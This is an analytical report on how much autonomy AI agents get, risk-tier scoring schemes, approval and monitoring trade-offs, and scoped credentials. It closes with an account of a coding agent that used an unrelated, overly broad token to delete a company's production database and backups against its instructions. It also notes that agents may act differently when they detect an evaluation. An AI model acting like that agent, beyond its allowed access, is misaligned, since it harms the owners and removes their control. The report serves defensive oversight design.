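Mitchell and colleagues also consider the view that highly capable autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. This seems right, because most of the proposed benefits come from the system's capability and don't obviously require people to give up the power to refuse an action.

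### Oversight without approving every action

Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which need not involve approving each action. It bases this on how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes both patterns as a sign that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, and it opposes rules that would require people to approve every action.

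More interruptions don't prove better supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor fewer approval requests, since frequent requests make its product less convenient.

Monitoring works only if there is time to intervene. A user can stop a coding agent halfway through rewriting a file, or restore the old version afterward. Nobody could have interrupted the agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. Anthropic's case is therefore convincing for slow or reversible actions but weak for fast, irreversible ones. The company makes a similar exception in practice, still advising users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

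The study also offers some evidence that people already match autonomy to consequence. Claude rated tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while watching an inbox for urgent messages averaged 1.7 and 7.5. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 and 7.7, but that risk score seems low, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades used real money.

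### Earned trust

Many people would object that a reliable agent should earn more freedom whatever the stakes, as a reliable employee does. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's own staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company believes models can already handle more autonomy than people give them.

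Reliability does count under the break-even rule. If an agent's error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the break-even loss rises from $6,250 to $62,500. But the threshold is still finite, and the evidence needed to justify raising it grows in proportion. The agent should act alone with $6.25 million at risk only if its error rate is no higher than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take about three million actions without an error.

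An agent's clean record on small refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle large ones, and one model's record may not apply to its replacement. The Five Eyes agencies say that agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

Reliability can also make supervision worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when a system is usually right, people are more likely to trust it when it fails. So as $p$ falls, $d$ may fall too, making review worthwhile less often than the agent's improvement alone would suggest. For severe losses, that is a reason to rely more on hard limits, which work without anyone having to stay alert.

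A sensible policy would give an agent more autonomy as it earns trust, up to a limit set by the blast radius of its actions. Companies already treat people this way. A trusted accountant may pay routine bills alone but still need a second signature for a large transfer. The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend that organisations expand an agent's autonomy and access in phases and reduce them after failures. They also suggest that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. They don't specify how many successful actions an agent should complete before it gets more autonomy, so each organisation has to choose its own standard.

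The ceiling on an agent's autonomy can change when the consequences of its actions change. If the web shop gains a tested way to undo a bad release in minutes, its agent can safely have more freedom even if it is no more reliable. As safeguards such as real-time detection of unusual behaviour improve, Dayos plans to reconsider some of the tasks it currently bars.

### The cost of withholding autonomy

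Restricting an agent's autonomy also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may reflect which users chose auto mode, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

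Too many approval requests can also make people less safe. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without an approval request. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode partly because its engineers were tired of approval requests and were bypassing the checks.

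Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a controlled comparison, because users chose their own mode and the sample contains only flagged sessions. Still, the result counts against the assumption that asking a person is always safer.

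Sometimes delay accounts for most of the cost of review. Suppose the web shop's checkout fails at night and the engineer won't be available for three hours. Waiting would cost $12,000 in sales, bringing the total cost of review to $12,005. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even loss rises to about $15 million. The shop could reasonably let the agent restore the last working version without approval, since engineers have already tested that version and can reverse the change, but still require approval for new code.

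## Scoring systems that turn consequence into a level

The break-even rule requires a probability and a dollar loss, and companies rarely know either for most of what their agents do. But they can usually judge whether an agent's access is narrow or broad, and several groups have published schemes that combine such judgements into a risk tier, which determines the controls an agent must have. The schemes use similar questions but combine the answers differently, and the same agent can be in the top tier of one and the bottom tier of another.

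### Multiplying four ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) rates a whole AI system, often one from an outside vendor, on four factors. Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. The others are autonomy, permission (what the system can access and change) and impact, the Alliance's term for blast radius. The Alliance multiplies the four ratings:

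$$\text{system risk} = \text{criticality} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{permission} \times \text{impact}.$$

The system's tier then determines how many of the Alliance's roughly 240 security controls it needs. A low-risk system might need only a core subset, and a high-risk one needs nearly all of them.

The paper is inconsistent about its scale. The text describes five points, but the scoring table has only three (1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high). In one example, a tool that suggests marketing content gets 1 on every factor, for a total of 1. In the other, an agent that can change access rules in live systems gets 3, 2, 3 and 3, with a listed total of 48. Those ratings multiply to 54, and no four whole numbers from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The Cloud Security Alliance had already given 48 in a preview two weeks earlier, so it probably isn't a last-minute typing error. An earlier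 draft may have used a longer scale, since 4 × 4 × 3 × 1 is 48.

More seriously, the paper gives no numerical cut-offs for low, medium and high. Each company has to choose its own, so two companies could give an agent the same ratings and still put it in different tiers.

Choosing cut-offs is hard because the product can rank systems in a strange order. Suppose a company uses a scale from 1 to 4 and calls any total of 25 or more high. Here are two systems it might rate:

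| Criticality, autonomy, permission, impact | Product | Average | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 16 (medium) | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 27 (high) | 2.5 | 3 |

Multiplying the ratings places the system with the greatest possible impact at medium and the one with the least possible impact at high. Averaging the ratings doesn't distinguish the two, and using only the highest rating reverses their order. The published 1-to-3 scale has the same problem, because ratings of 3, 1, 1 and 3 multiply to 9, while ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 1 multiply to 27.

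The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the harm that is plausible given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted, so the impact rating already accounts for any limits on them. If the rating is still at its maximum, those limits haven't helped. One of the paper's examples of high risk is a medical system that recommends treatments or doses, because a clinician who trusts a wrong recommendation could harm a patient. By the paper's definitions, such a system would plausibly get 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy because it only recommends, 2 for permission because it reads sensitive data, and 3 for impact. The product is 18 out of a possible 81. A system rated 3 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 2 for permission and 1 for impact also scores 18, even though its worst failure would do little damage.

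The definition of impact also makes the formula count some things twice. If a company narrows a system's permissions, the permission and impact ratings may both fall from 3 to 2, cutting the score by more than half.

### Why arithmetic on ranks misleads

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that the CBRA score "quantifies the potential consequences of failure or misuse". Ratings like low, medium and high can't do that, because they rank consequences without measuring how much they differ. A high-impact failure would be rated 3 whether it did three times as much damage as a low-impact one or ten thousand times as much.

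*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains that an ordinal scale defines only which rating is higher, so there is no mathematical basis for adding or multiplying the ratings. The size of a step can also differ greatly between factors. One step on the impact scale may mean a hundredfold increase in harm, while one on the autonomy scale may mean a modest change in supervision, but the formula counts each as one step.

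A simple test of a scoring system is to change the numbers assigned to the ratings while keeping their order. Suppose the score is the product of four ratings, and that system A has one high and three low ratings while system B has two medium and two low. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, A scores 3 and B scores 4. If high is 5 instead, A scores 5 and B still scores 4. A now ranks as riskier than B, although neither system has changed and 5 is as legitimate a number for "high" as 3.

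When ratings are multiplied, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand, according to *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on computer security scoring that uses numerical values of the kind found in standards. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers safety checks in radiotherapy, notes that multiplication can also give too much weight to middling ratings. A severe but rare failure can then rank below one that is moderate in every respect.

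Averages have a similar weakness, because low ratings dilute high ones. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a weighted average of autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how often a system's policy changes, each rated from 1 to 3. It provisionally sets the threshold for mandatory controls at 2.5. If the weights are equal and 3 is the riskiest rating, a system rated 3 for blast radius and reversibility and 1 for the other two averages 2.0. It would fall below the threshold even though its mistakes are as large and permanent as the scale allows.

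None of this rules out multiplying actual quantities, as the break-even rule does. CBRA's product may also be defensible as a rough way to decide which of two hundred vendors to look at first. The Cloud Security Alliance sensibly advises companies to keep all four ratings because systems with the same score can have "very different risk shapes". A company that does so can base its rules on the ratings rather than on the score, for example by requiring strict controls whenever impact is 3.

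### Going by the highest rating

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* takes roughly that approach. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including blast radius, reversibility, action authority, data sensitivity and persistence (how long the agent keeps its memory). An agent is placed in Tier 3, the top tier, if it scores a 3 on any dimension or has Level 5 autonomy on the Feng scale.

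ARC's illustrative scores for physical agents, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, show why this matters:

| Dimensions | Rating |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 3 each |
| Temporal coupling (how far one action leads to others), persistence, data sensitivity | 2 each |
| The other five | 1 each |

The four 3s, three 2s and five 1s total 23, for an average of about 1.92. This is below the middle of the scale and lower than the 2.08 for a typical agent that calls outside software under ARC. A surgical robot scores lower because it doesn't supervise other agents and has few ways to send data out, but neither makes it safer for the patient. Physical agents are still in Tier 3 because any one of the four 3s is enough to put them there.

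ARC also calculates an average, which is meant to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but under the published rules the average never changes the result. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy level, an agent's tier is its highest rating. Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension, so the average there is always 1. An agent with a 2 on any dimension and no 3s is in Tier 2 whatever its average.

This rule is hard to game, but it does little to distinguish between agents. Of the seven types of agent ARC scores, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. The gym-booking assistant would probably be in Tier 3 too, because it acted in another organisation's system and ARC gives a score of 3 for reaching third-party systems. That would put it in the same tier as the surgical robot. Tier 3 controls include outside validation, regulatory reporting and possibly approval by the company's board.

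The paper addresses the possible objection that ARC is too restrictive. It notes that such a rule might have discouraged software that listens to medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service, which has high-risk features but makes clinics more efficient. It argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that finding the dangerous property early gives developers time to build protections.

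That answer is convincing for blast radius and reversibility, where a single high rating can mean a disaster, but weaker for persistence. An agent that remembers a user's favourite recipes for years gets a 3, even if it can only suggest meals. It would make more sense to let only the dimensions that measure consequence set the tier, and to use the others to choose specific controls.

Using the highest rating also doesn't protect against a rating that is too low. ARC describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and its rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet its illustrative transaction agent gets 1 for action authority, the rating for agents that only read or advise, and 1 for reversibility, the rating for agents whose actions can all be undone. It ends up in Tier 2, although the rubric's wording would put it in Tier 3.

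### Combining impact, autonomy and tools

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj combine an agent's impact $I$ from 1 to 10, its autonomy $A$ from 1 to 5, and a tool score $T$:

$$R = 0.6 \times (I \times A) + 0.4 \times T.$$

Each tool adds to $T$ according to what it can do. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads outside data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. $T$ can't exceed 20. An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in Tier 1, which here is the riskiest tier. One that scores below 15.2 is in Tier 3, and the rest are in Tier 2.

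For example, an agent that executes trades has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13. Its total is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, which is well inside Tier 1.

The cap on $T$ prevents an agent from ranking too high just because it has many tools, as it could under a simpler formula. One of the simulated agents indexes documents with 60 read-only tools but has an impact of only 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the formula just added the tool weights to $I \times A$, the indexer would score 32 and outrank an agent that appraises collateral, which would score 29. With the cap and the weights, the indexer scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. Tools can never add more than 8 points, so no agent can leave the lowest tier just by having many of them. The tool score itself is still not sensible, because the indexer gets 20 and the trading agent only 13, although the indexer can't change anything.

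Multiplying impact by autonomy causes more trouble. An agent has an autonomy of 1 if a person approves every action. Even with the maximum impact and tool scores, it can reach only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so it is always in the lowest tier. Agents in that tier need only checks on their outputs, while those in Tier 1 must also pass tests against prompt injection. A payments agent that needs approval for every transfer would therefore skip the prompt-injection tests, though under ARC's rubric it would be in the top tier. This relies heavily on the approver to catch bad transfers, but most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through.

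Under the same arithmetic, a daily review of the logs counts as a strong safeguard. An agent that acts alone has an autonomy of 3 if a person reviews its actions once a day, so the most it can score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. That is too low for Tier 1, the riskiest tier, even if the agent makes irreversible trades all day before anyone reviews them.

The definition of impact makes this worse because it also depends on human oversight. An impact of 10 means direct write access to something like a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", and an impact of 5 means recommendations to a human decision-maker. Adding an approval step therefore lowers both factors and could reduce $I \times A$ tenfold, from 10 × 5 to 5 × 1.

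### Scoring each proposed change

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, score each change that an agent proposes to make to computer infrastructure, so one agent can get different levels for different actions. The agent has no credentials of its own. Software turns its request into a precise description of the change and how to reverse it, collects evidence such as error reports, and calculates a score:

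$$\mathcal{R}(C) = \alpha B + \beta P + \gamma D + \delta I + \eta U.$$

$B$ is the blast radius of the change $C$, $P$ is the extra privilege it needs, $D$ is the sensitivity of the data, $I$ is irreversibility, and $U$ is uncertainty about the evidence. The Greek letters are weights. The system combines the score with the organisation's policy and any legal restrictions to choose a level:

| Level | Example | What the change requires |
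|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | Nothing, because the agent only reads |
| L1 | Restarting a batch of programs | The agent drafts the change and an operator submits it |
| L2 | Restarting a program that stores no data | An automatic policy check |
| L3 | Adding servers or restoring an earlier release | Agreement among several automated validators |
| L4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | Validators' agreement and signatures from people |
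| L5 | Deleting audit logs | No approval is enough |

In the main example, a service is running slowly and an agent proposes a firewall rule to let in traffic on port 443, the usual port for secure web connections. The system records the target, the slow response times, an incident ticket and how to reverse the change (delete the rule). It scores the change at 8.5 and assigns L4, so automated validators review it and then people have to sign it. A separate program, which holds the credentials, makes the change only after they sign.

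Readers can't check the 8.5 from the paper, because He and Yu don't publish the weights, the value of each term or the score at which L4 begins. They say firewall changes get a high blast-radius score because they alter a live network's exposure. That seems right, because although the rule is easy to delete, deleting it wouldn't undo anything an intruder had done while it was in place.

From L2 upward, a higher number means more control over the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's autonomy levels run the other way, with an action that needs a person's approval at Level 1. A company that applied a policy of "nothing above Level 3" to the L scale would forbid the firewall changes that people sign for and allow an agent to restore an old release with no person involved. The bottom of the L scale is also out of order, because L1 needs an operator while L2 and L3 don't.

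A weighted sum, like an average, can dilute a serious problem. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 10 and each weight is 0.2. A completely irreversible change that gets 1 for blast radius, privilege and data sensitivity and 0 for uncertainty would score only 2.6. Deleting a small audit log might get similar scores. In He and Yu's system, a good safeguard is that policy can impose a stricter path on a whole class of actions, as the ban on deleting audit logs does, and a low score can't override it.

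The uncertainty term is also useful because it raises the score when evidence is missing or out of date, making the change more likely to need a person. Under the other three schemes, an assessor who knows little about an agent could easily give it low ratings.

### Whether likelihood belongs in the score

CBRA leaves out likelihood, so a system that fails daily and one that fails once a decade can get the same score. The Cloud Security Alliance says it omits likelihood because threats keep changing, while the potential impact of a failure is more constant. That makes sense for deciding what an agent may do alone, because the worst case is a better guide than the likelihood of failure.

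GovTech's *For AI Developers*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, instead multiplies an impact rating by a likelihood rating. In its worked example of a fact-checking agent, the organisation treats a risk as relevant if it scores at least 3 × 3. On a five-point scale, a risk with the lowest likelihood could not reach that threshold, even if it would destroy the organisation.

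CBRA also partly reflects likelihood, because it multiplies by autonomy, which Singapore's IMDA counts among the factors that make harm more likely. It would be clearer to label autonomy as an estimate of likelihood, or to leave it out and use the remaining factors to decide how much autonomy the system should have. Otherwise, a company that uses the score to choose an autonomy level has to assume a level before it can calculate the score.

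For common mistakes, testing can supply better numbers than ratings. Lassiter and Bent describe a risk measure that multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the violation. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of test tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its risk is 0.01. Multiplying by the probability makes sense here because it is a measured frequency. The measure could help a company choose between two agents for the same job, but it wouldn't show how either behaves under an attack that the tests didn't include.

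### Scores that already count the controls

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before controls, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. CBRA mixes the two. The Cloud Security Alliance tells assessors to lower a system's autonomy rating if it has enforced guardrails such as approval steps, automatic cut-offs and complete action logs, but the resulting score then determines which controls the system needs. Including logs is odd, because they record what a system did without limiting what it can do.

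CBRA's scoring can become circular, because controls that lower a system's score can also remove the requirement for an audit of those controls. Suppose a system is rated 3 on all four factors, which multiply to a score of 81. The company adds approval steps, narrows the permissions and makes changes easier to reverse, which brings the ratings to 3, 2, 2 and 2 and the score to 24. If the company's high tier starts at 25, the system is now medium-risk. CBRA calls for independent audits at least once a year in the high tier but leaves outside audits voluntary in the medium tier. The company could then drop the audit that would have shown whether anyone reads the approval requests.

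Counting controls in the score is reasonable because they reduce risk, and a score that excluded them would give companies no incentive to add any. The Alliance also wants companies to rescore a system after material changes and to demand data proving that the controls are in use. An organisation could also score each system twice, using the inherent score to choose the required controls and the residual score to judge whether they are enough.

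A scheme that scores risk before controls still has to define what counts as a control. Taken literally, "before controls" could mean imagining that every agent has an administrator's password, which would put them all in the top tier. One workable rule is to count the limits on an agent's permissions in the inherent score, but not approvals or monitoring, which work only if someone pays attention. ARC is less affected by this problem because, although adding an approval step lowers an agent's autonomy rating, an agent whose actions are irreversible still has a 3 and stays in Tier 3.

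### Evidence that the scores work

None of the four schemes comes with a test against real incidents. CBRA offers examples, and ARC's scores are illustrative profiles of typical agents. ARC draws on disclosed attacks for its list of risks specific to coding assistants, but that list affects the recommended controls, not the tier. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj scored 17 invented agents and say a real institution would need to use its own data to set the cap on tools, which they put at 20.

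The most evidence comes from He and Yu, who ran a prototype on 500 proposed changes, five times each, after three engineers had decided how the system should handle each one. The scorer chose the same path as the engineers in 96.8% of cases, and the system needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than sending every change to a person. It also let through unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 changes a day would let through about four unsafe ones, although the test set may have contained more dangerous requests than ordinary work does.

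These results show that software can largely reproduce the judgement of three engineers, but not that their judgement predicts harm, because the prototype only simulated the changes. The agreement figure also doesn't separate cases where the scorer was too strict, which wastes time, from cases where it was too lenient, which is dangerous. He and Yu describe a way to tune the weights by replaying past incidents, which would be a step towards a proper test.

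In a fair test of a scoring scheme, assessors would have to work from documents written before each incident, without knowing what happened, because anyone who knew about the Medicare intrusion would give OpenAI's agent the top rating for reach. They would also have to score similar agents that caused no trouble. Otherwise, a scheme that put every agent in the top tier would appear to have predicted every incident.

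Companies can check consistency much more cheaply by having several people score the same agent separately. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* acknowledges that users may interpret its rubric differently. Basing the tier on the highest rating magnifies these differences, because one wrong 3 is enough to put an agent in the top tier. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the errors are independent, about 46% of the agents that belong in lower tiers would end up in the top one (1 − 0.95¹²).

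Agreement between assessors won't help if they all work from the same incomplete inventory. Working from the official diagram, the web shop's engineers might rate their coding agent 3, 2, 2 and 2 on CBRA, for a score of 24. If they knew about the copied password, they would raise the permission and impact ratings to 3, and the score would be 54.

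## Scoped credentials and other hard limits

A risk tier has no effect until some system enforces it. The web shop's engineers may put their coding agent in the top tier because it can reach the live customer database, but it can still reach the database until they take away the copied password. The database software accepts a request if the credential permits it and refuses it otherwise, whether the agent is confused, hijacked or working perfectly. An agent's credentials therefore limit what it can do in every system that checks them.

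A scoped credential works only for specified actions, resources, amounts or times. If the shop replaced the copied password with a credential that could only read the product catalogue, the agent couldn't see customer records or change a price, whatever instructions it received.

### How a service checks a token

Many web services issue scoped credentials through OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. For example, an employee could use OAuth to let an agent look up her meetings.

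1. The agent's software requests a scope, such as "read calendar".
2. An authorization server, which the calendar provider usually runs, confirms who the employee is and asks her to agree.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each request.
4. The calendar service checks the token every time and either carries out the request or refuses it.

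| Check | What the token permits | A request the service refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Reading | Deleting a meeting |
| Resource | The employee's own calendar | Reading her manager's calendar |
| Audience (the service the token is for) | The calendar service | Using the same token to open her email |
| Expiry | Use until 10:30 | Anything after 10:30 |

Authorization servers commonly sign their tokens, so an agent that edited one to add a permission would invalidate the signature.

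The weak point of scoped credentials is usually the meaning of the scopes. Each service defines its own, so "write" may include deletion at one service and exclude it at another. A token with three scopes at four services also covers all 12 combinations, so a program that requests "read" for payroll and "write" for the staff wiki may also be able to write to payroll.

### Passing on part of a permission

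Agents often call a service that has to call another service. If the first service forwards the user's token, the second can do everything the token permits. *RFC 8693*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a way to exchange the token for a narrower one. In its example, a service trades the token it received for one that works only at a single back-end service and expires after a minute.

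The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation. With impersonation, the back-end service can't distinguish the agent from the user. A delegation token names both, so a log can show that the agent acted and on whose behalf. If the agent hands the work to a second agent, the token can list both agents in order. However, services that follow the standard must base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, so they can't refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled it earlier.

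A token exchange also doesn't link the new token's validity to the old one's. If the employee withdraws her permission, tokens already issued under it may keep working until they expire, which is a good reason to keep their lifetimes short.

### Limits on amounts and individual resources

A scope such as "make payments" can't express a limit like €45 to one merchant. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, a standard from May 2023, add a structured description of the permission to the request. The web shop could use the format to let its agent deploy to the test environment:

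```
{
  "type": "shop_deployment",
  "actions": ["deploy"],
  "locations": ["https://deploy.shop.example"],
  "identifier": "test-environment"
}
```

The authorization server puts this limit on the token, and the deployment service enforces it. The agent can use the same tool for every deployment, but the service refuses any request to deploy to production. The standard's examples include authorization for a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account, and a token that allows reading a folder but writing to only one item in it.

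Developers still have to write these requests carefully, because an entry permits every combination of the values it lists. An entry that lists reading and writing for contacts and photos permits all four combinations, so a program that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

The format is harder to use with unfamiliar services. Each service defines its own types, and there is no standard way to tell which of two requests is broader. The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up the types a service accepts, which the 2023 standard left to private agreement. Without such a lookup, an agent using a service for the first time will probably fall back on broad scopes.

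### Tokens bound to their holder

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, including a thief. An agent that finds one in a forgotten file can use it immediately.

A token can instead be bound to its holder. The holder's software signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the key linked to the token. A copied token is useless without the private key. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard for agents and other software acting on people's behalf, includes one such method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, as a building block.

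Binding a token to a key works only if the agent can't read the key, since an agent that finds both can use the token. Binding also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent sends its requests through the legitimate holder's software.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, up fourfold since the start of the year. The protocol's authorization rules therefore affect many agents.

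Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which date from 28 July 2026 and build on OAuth. The agent's software must name the tool server it wants a token for, and the tool server must reject tokens issued for any other service. If the tool server calls another service, it must obtain a separate token rather than forward the agent's. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the revision as turning lessons from earlier security failures into firm requirements.

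MCP also lets an agent start with a few scopes and add more as needed. If the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the tool server refuses and lists the missing scope, and the agent's software can request a new token that includes it.

These rules have several gaps:

- Authorization is optional, so a tool server can comply with MCP and check nothing.
- The rules cover connections over the web. Tool servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the agent directly take their credentials from the machine's settings.
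- If a tool server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should be minimal, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.
- When the agent's software asks for a new scope, it also asks to keep the old ones. This avoids repeated requests, but an agent's permissions tend to grow during a session, whereas least privilege would have them shrink as each task ends.

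### Proving who delegated what

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service receiving a request should be able to verify that the requester is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted this action. The paper proposes extending OAuth with a signed credential that contains the agent's identity, information about the user, and the agent's permissions.

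Their example is an agent that books a flight. They propose that the booking service store the user's card and enforce a spending limit. If the user instead pasted the card number into the conversation and told the agent to stay within a budget, the budget would depend on the agent's good behaviour. A person could also give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service would stop it from using work documents to fill in a personal form.

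The proposal is harder to apply when agents pass work along a chain. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace a request back to the original person. The token exchange standard can record the chain, but a service reading the record must trust that the issuer of the latest token copied the earlier steps correctly. The paper also warns that plain OAuth pushes developers towards reusing the user's token or giving the agent a broad permanent key, either of which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

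### Permissions for a single task

A token that suits an agent's whole job is usually too broad for any one task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. But its next task may be to fix a broken build, which involves writing code, and a token narrow enough for the summary would not allow that.

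*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers base an agent's permissions on its current task rather than on its permanent identity. A person or system must then decide which permissions each task needs.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can do this, using 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description came with the minimum set of permissions it required, out of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100. The results weight high-risk permissions more heavily:

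| Limit on the agent | Risk-weighted permissions removed |
|---|---|
| Its department's permissions | 27.9% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction for the task | 84.4% |

The improvement is large, but 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had set the limit for a usable system at below 10% beforehand. The 84.4% also includes needed permissions that the system removed, so a system that removed everything would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks, but it gave an unneeded permission to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

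Making a model stricter or more lenient may not solve this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't. An attacker who can influence the task description may also get broader permissions. Noyan acknowledges this weakness, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about PAuth, another system that derives a task's permissions from ordinary language. Deriving permissions per task is still worthwhile if the result can only narrow a fixed maximum, as in Noyan's design, where a department's limit applies even when the model is fooled.

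Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions instead. The agent has a small permanent set and can borrow more, up to a maximum its owner sets. Each loan expires and uses part of a budget that refills over time. As an illustration, they suggest relative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent sees how much of the budget each tool would use before it chooses one. This might help, because in an earlier test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether this information would change agents' choices, but the system could still refuse a loan to an agent that ignored it.

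### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. This appears to be the nine-second deletion that Jarmak relates, although the company did eventually get its data back.

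The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the company's test environment, it found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume and the backups attached to it.

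Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup in the meantime. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

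When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but it still deleted a database by other means.

Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main events. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes at once. The company offered four kinds of access:

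| Type | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants to an outside application |

Crane's token was an account token, the broadest type. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each one was "effectively root" (all-powerful). Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's list shows that tokens can be limited by environment or project, contrary to what Crane wrote. Crane seems to be right that ordinary tokens can't be limited by operation, because only the OAuth option offers detailed permissions, and Railway designed it for outside applications.

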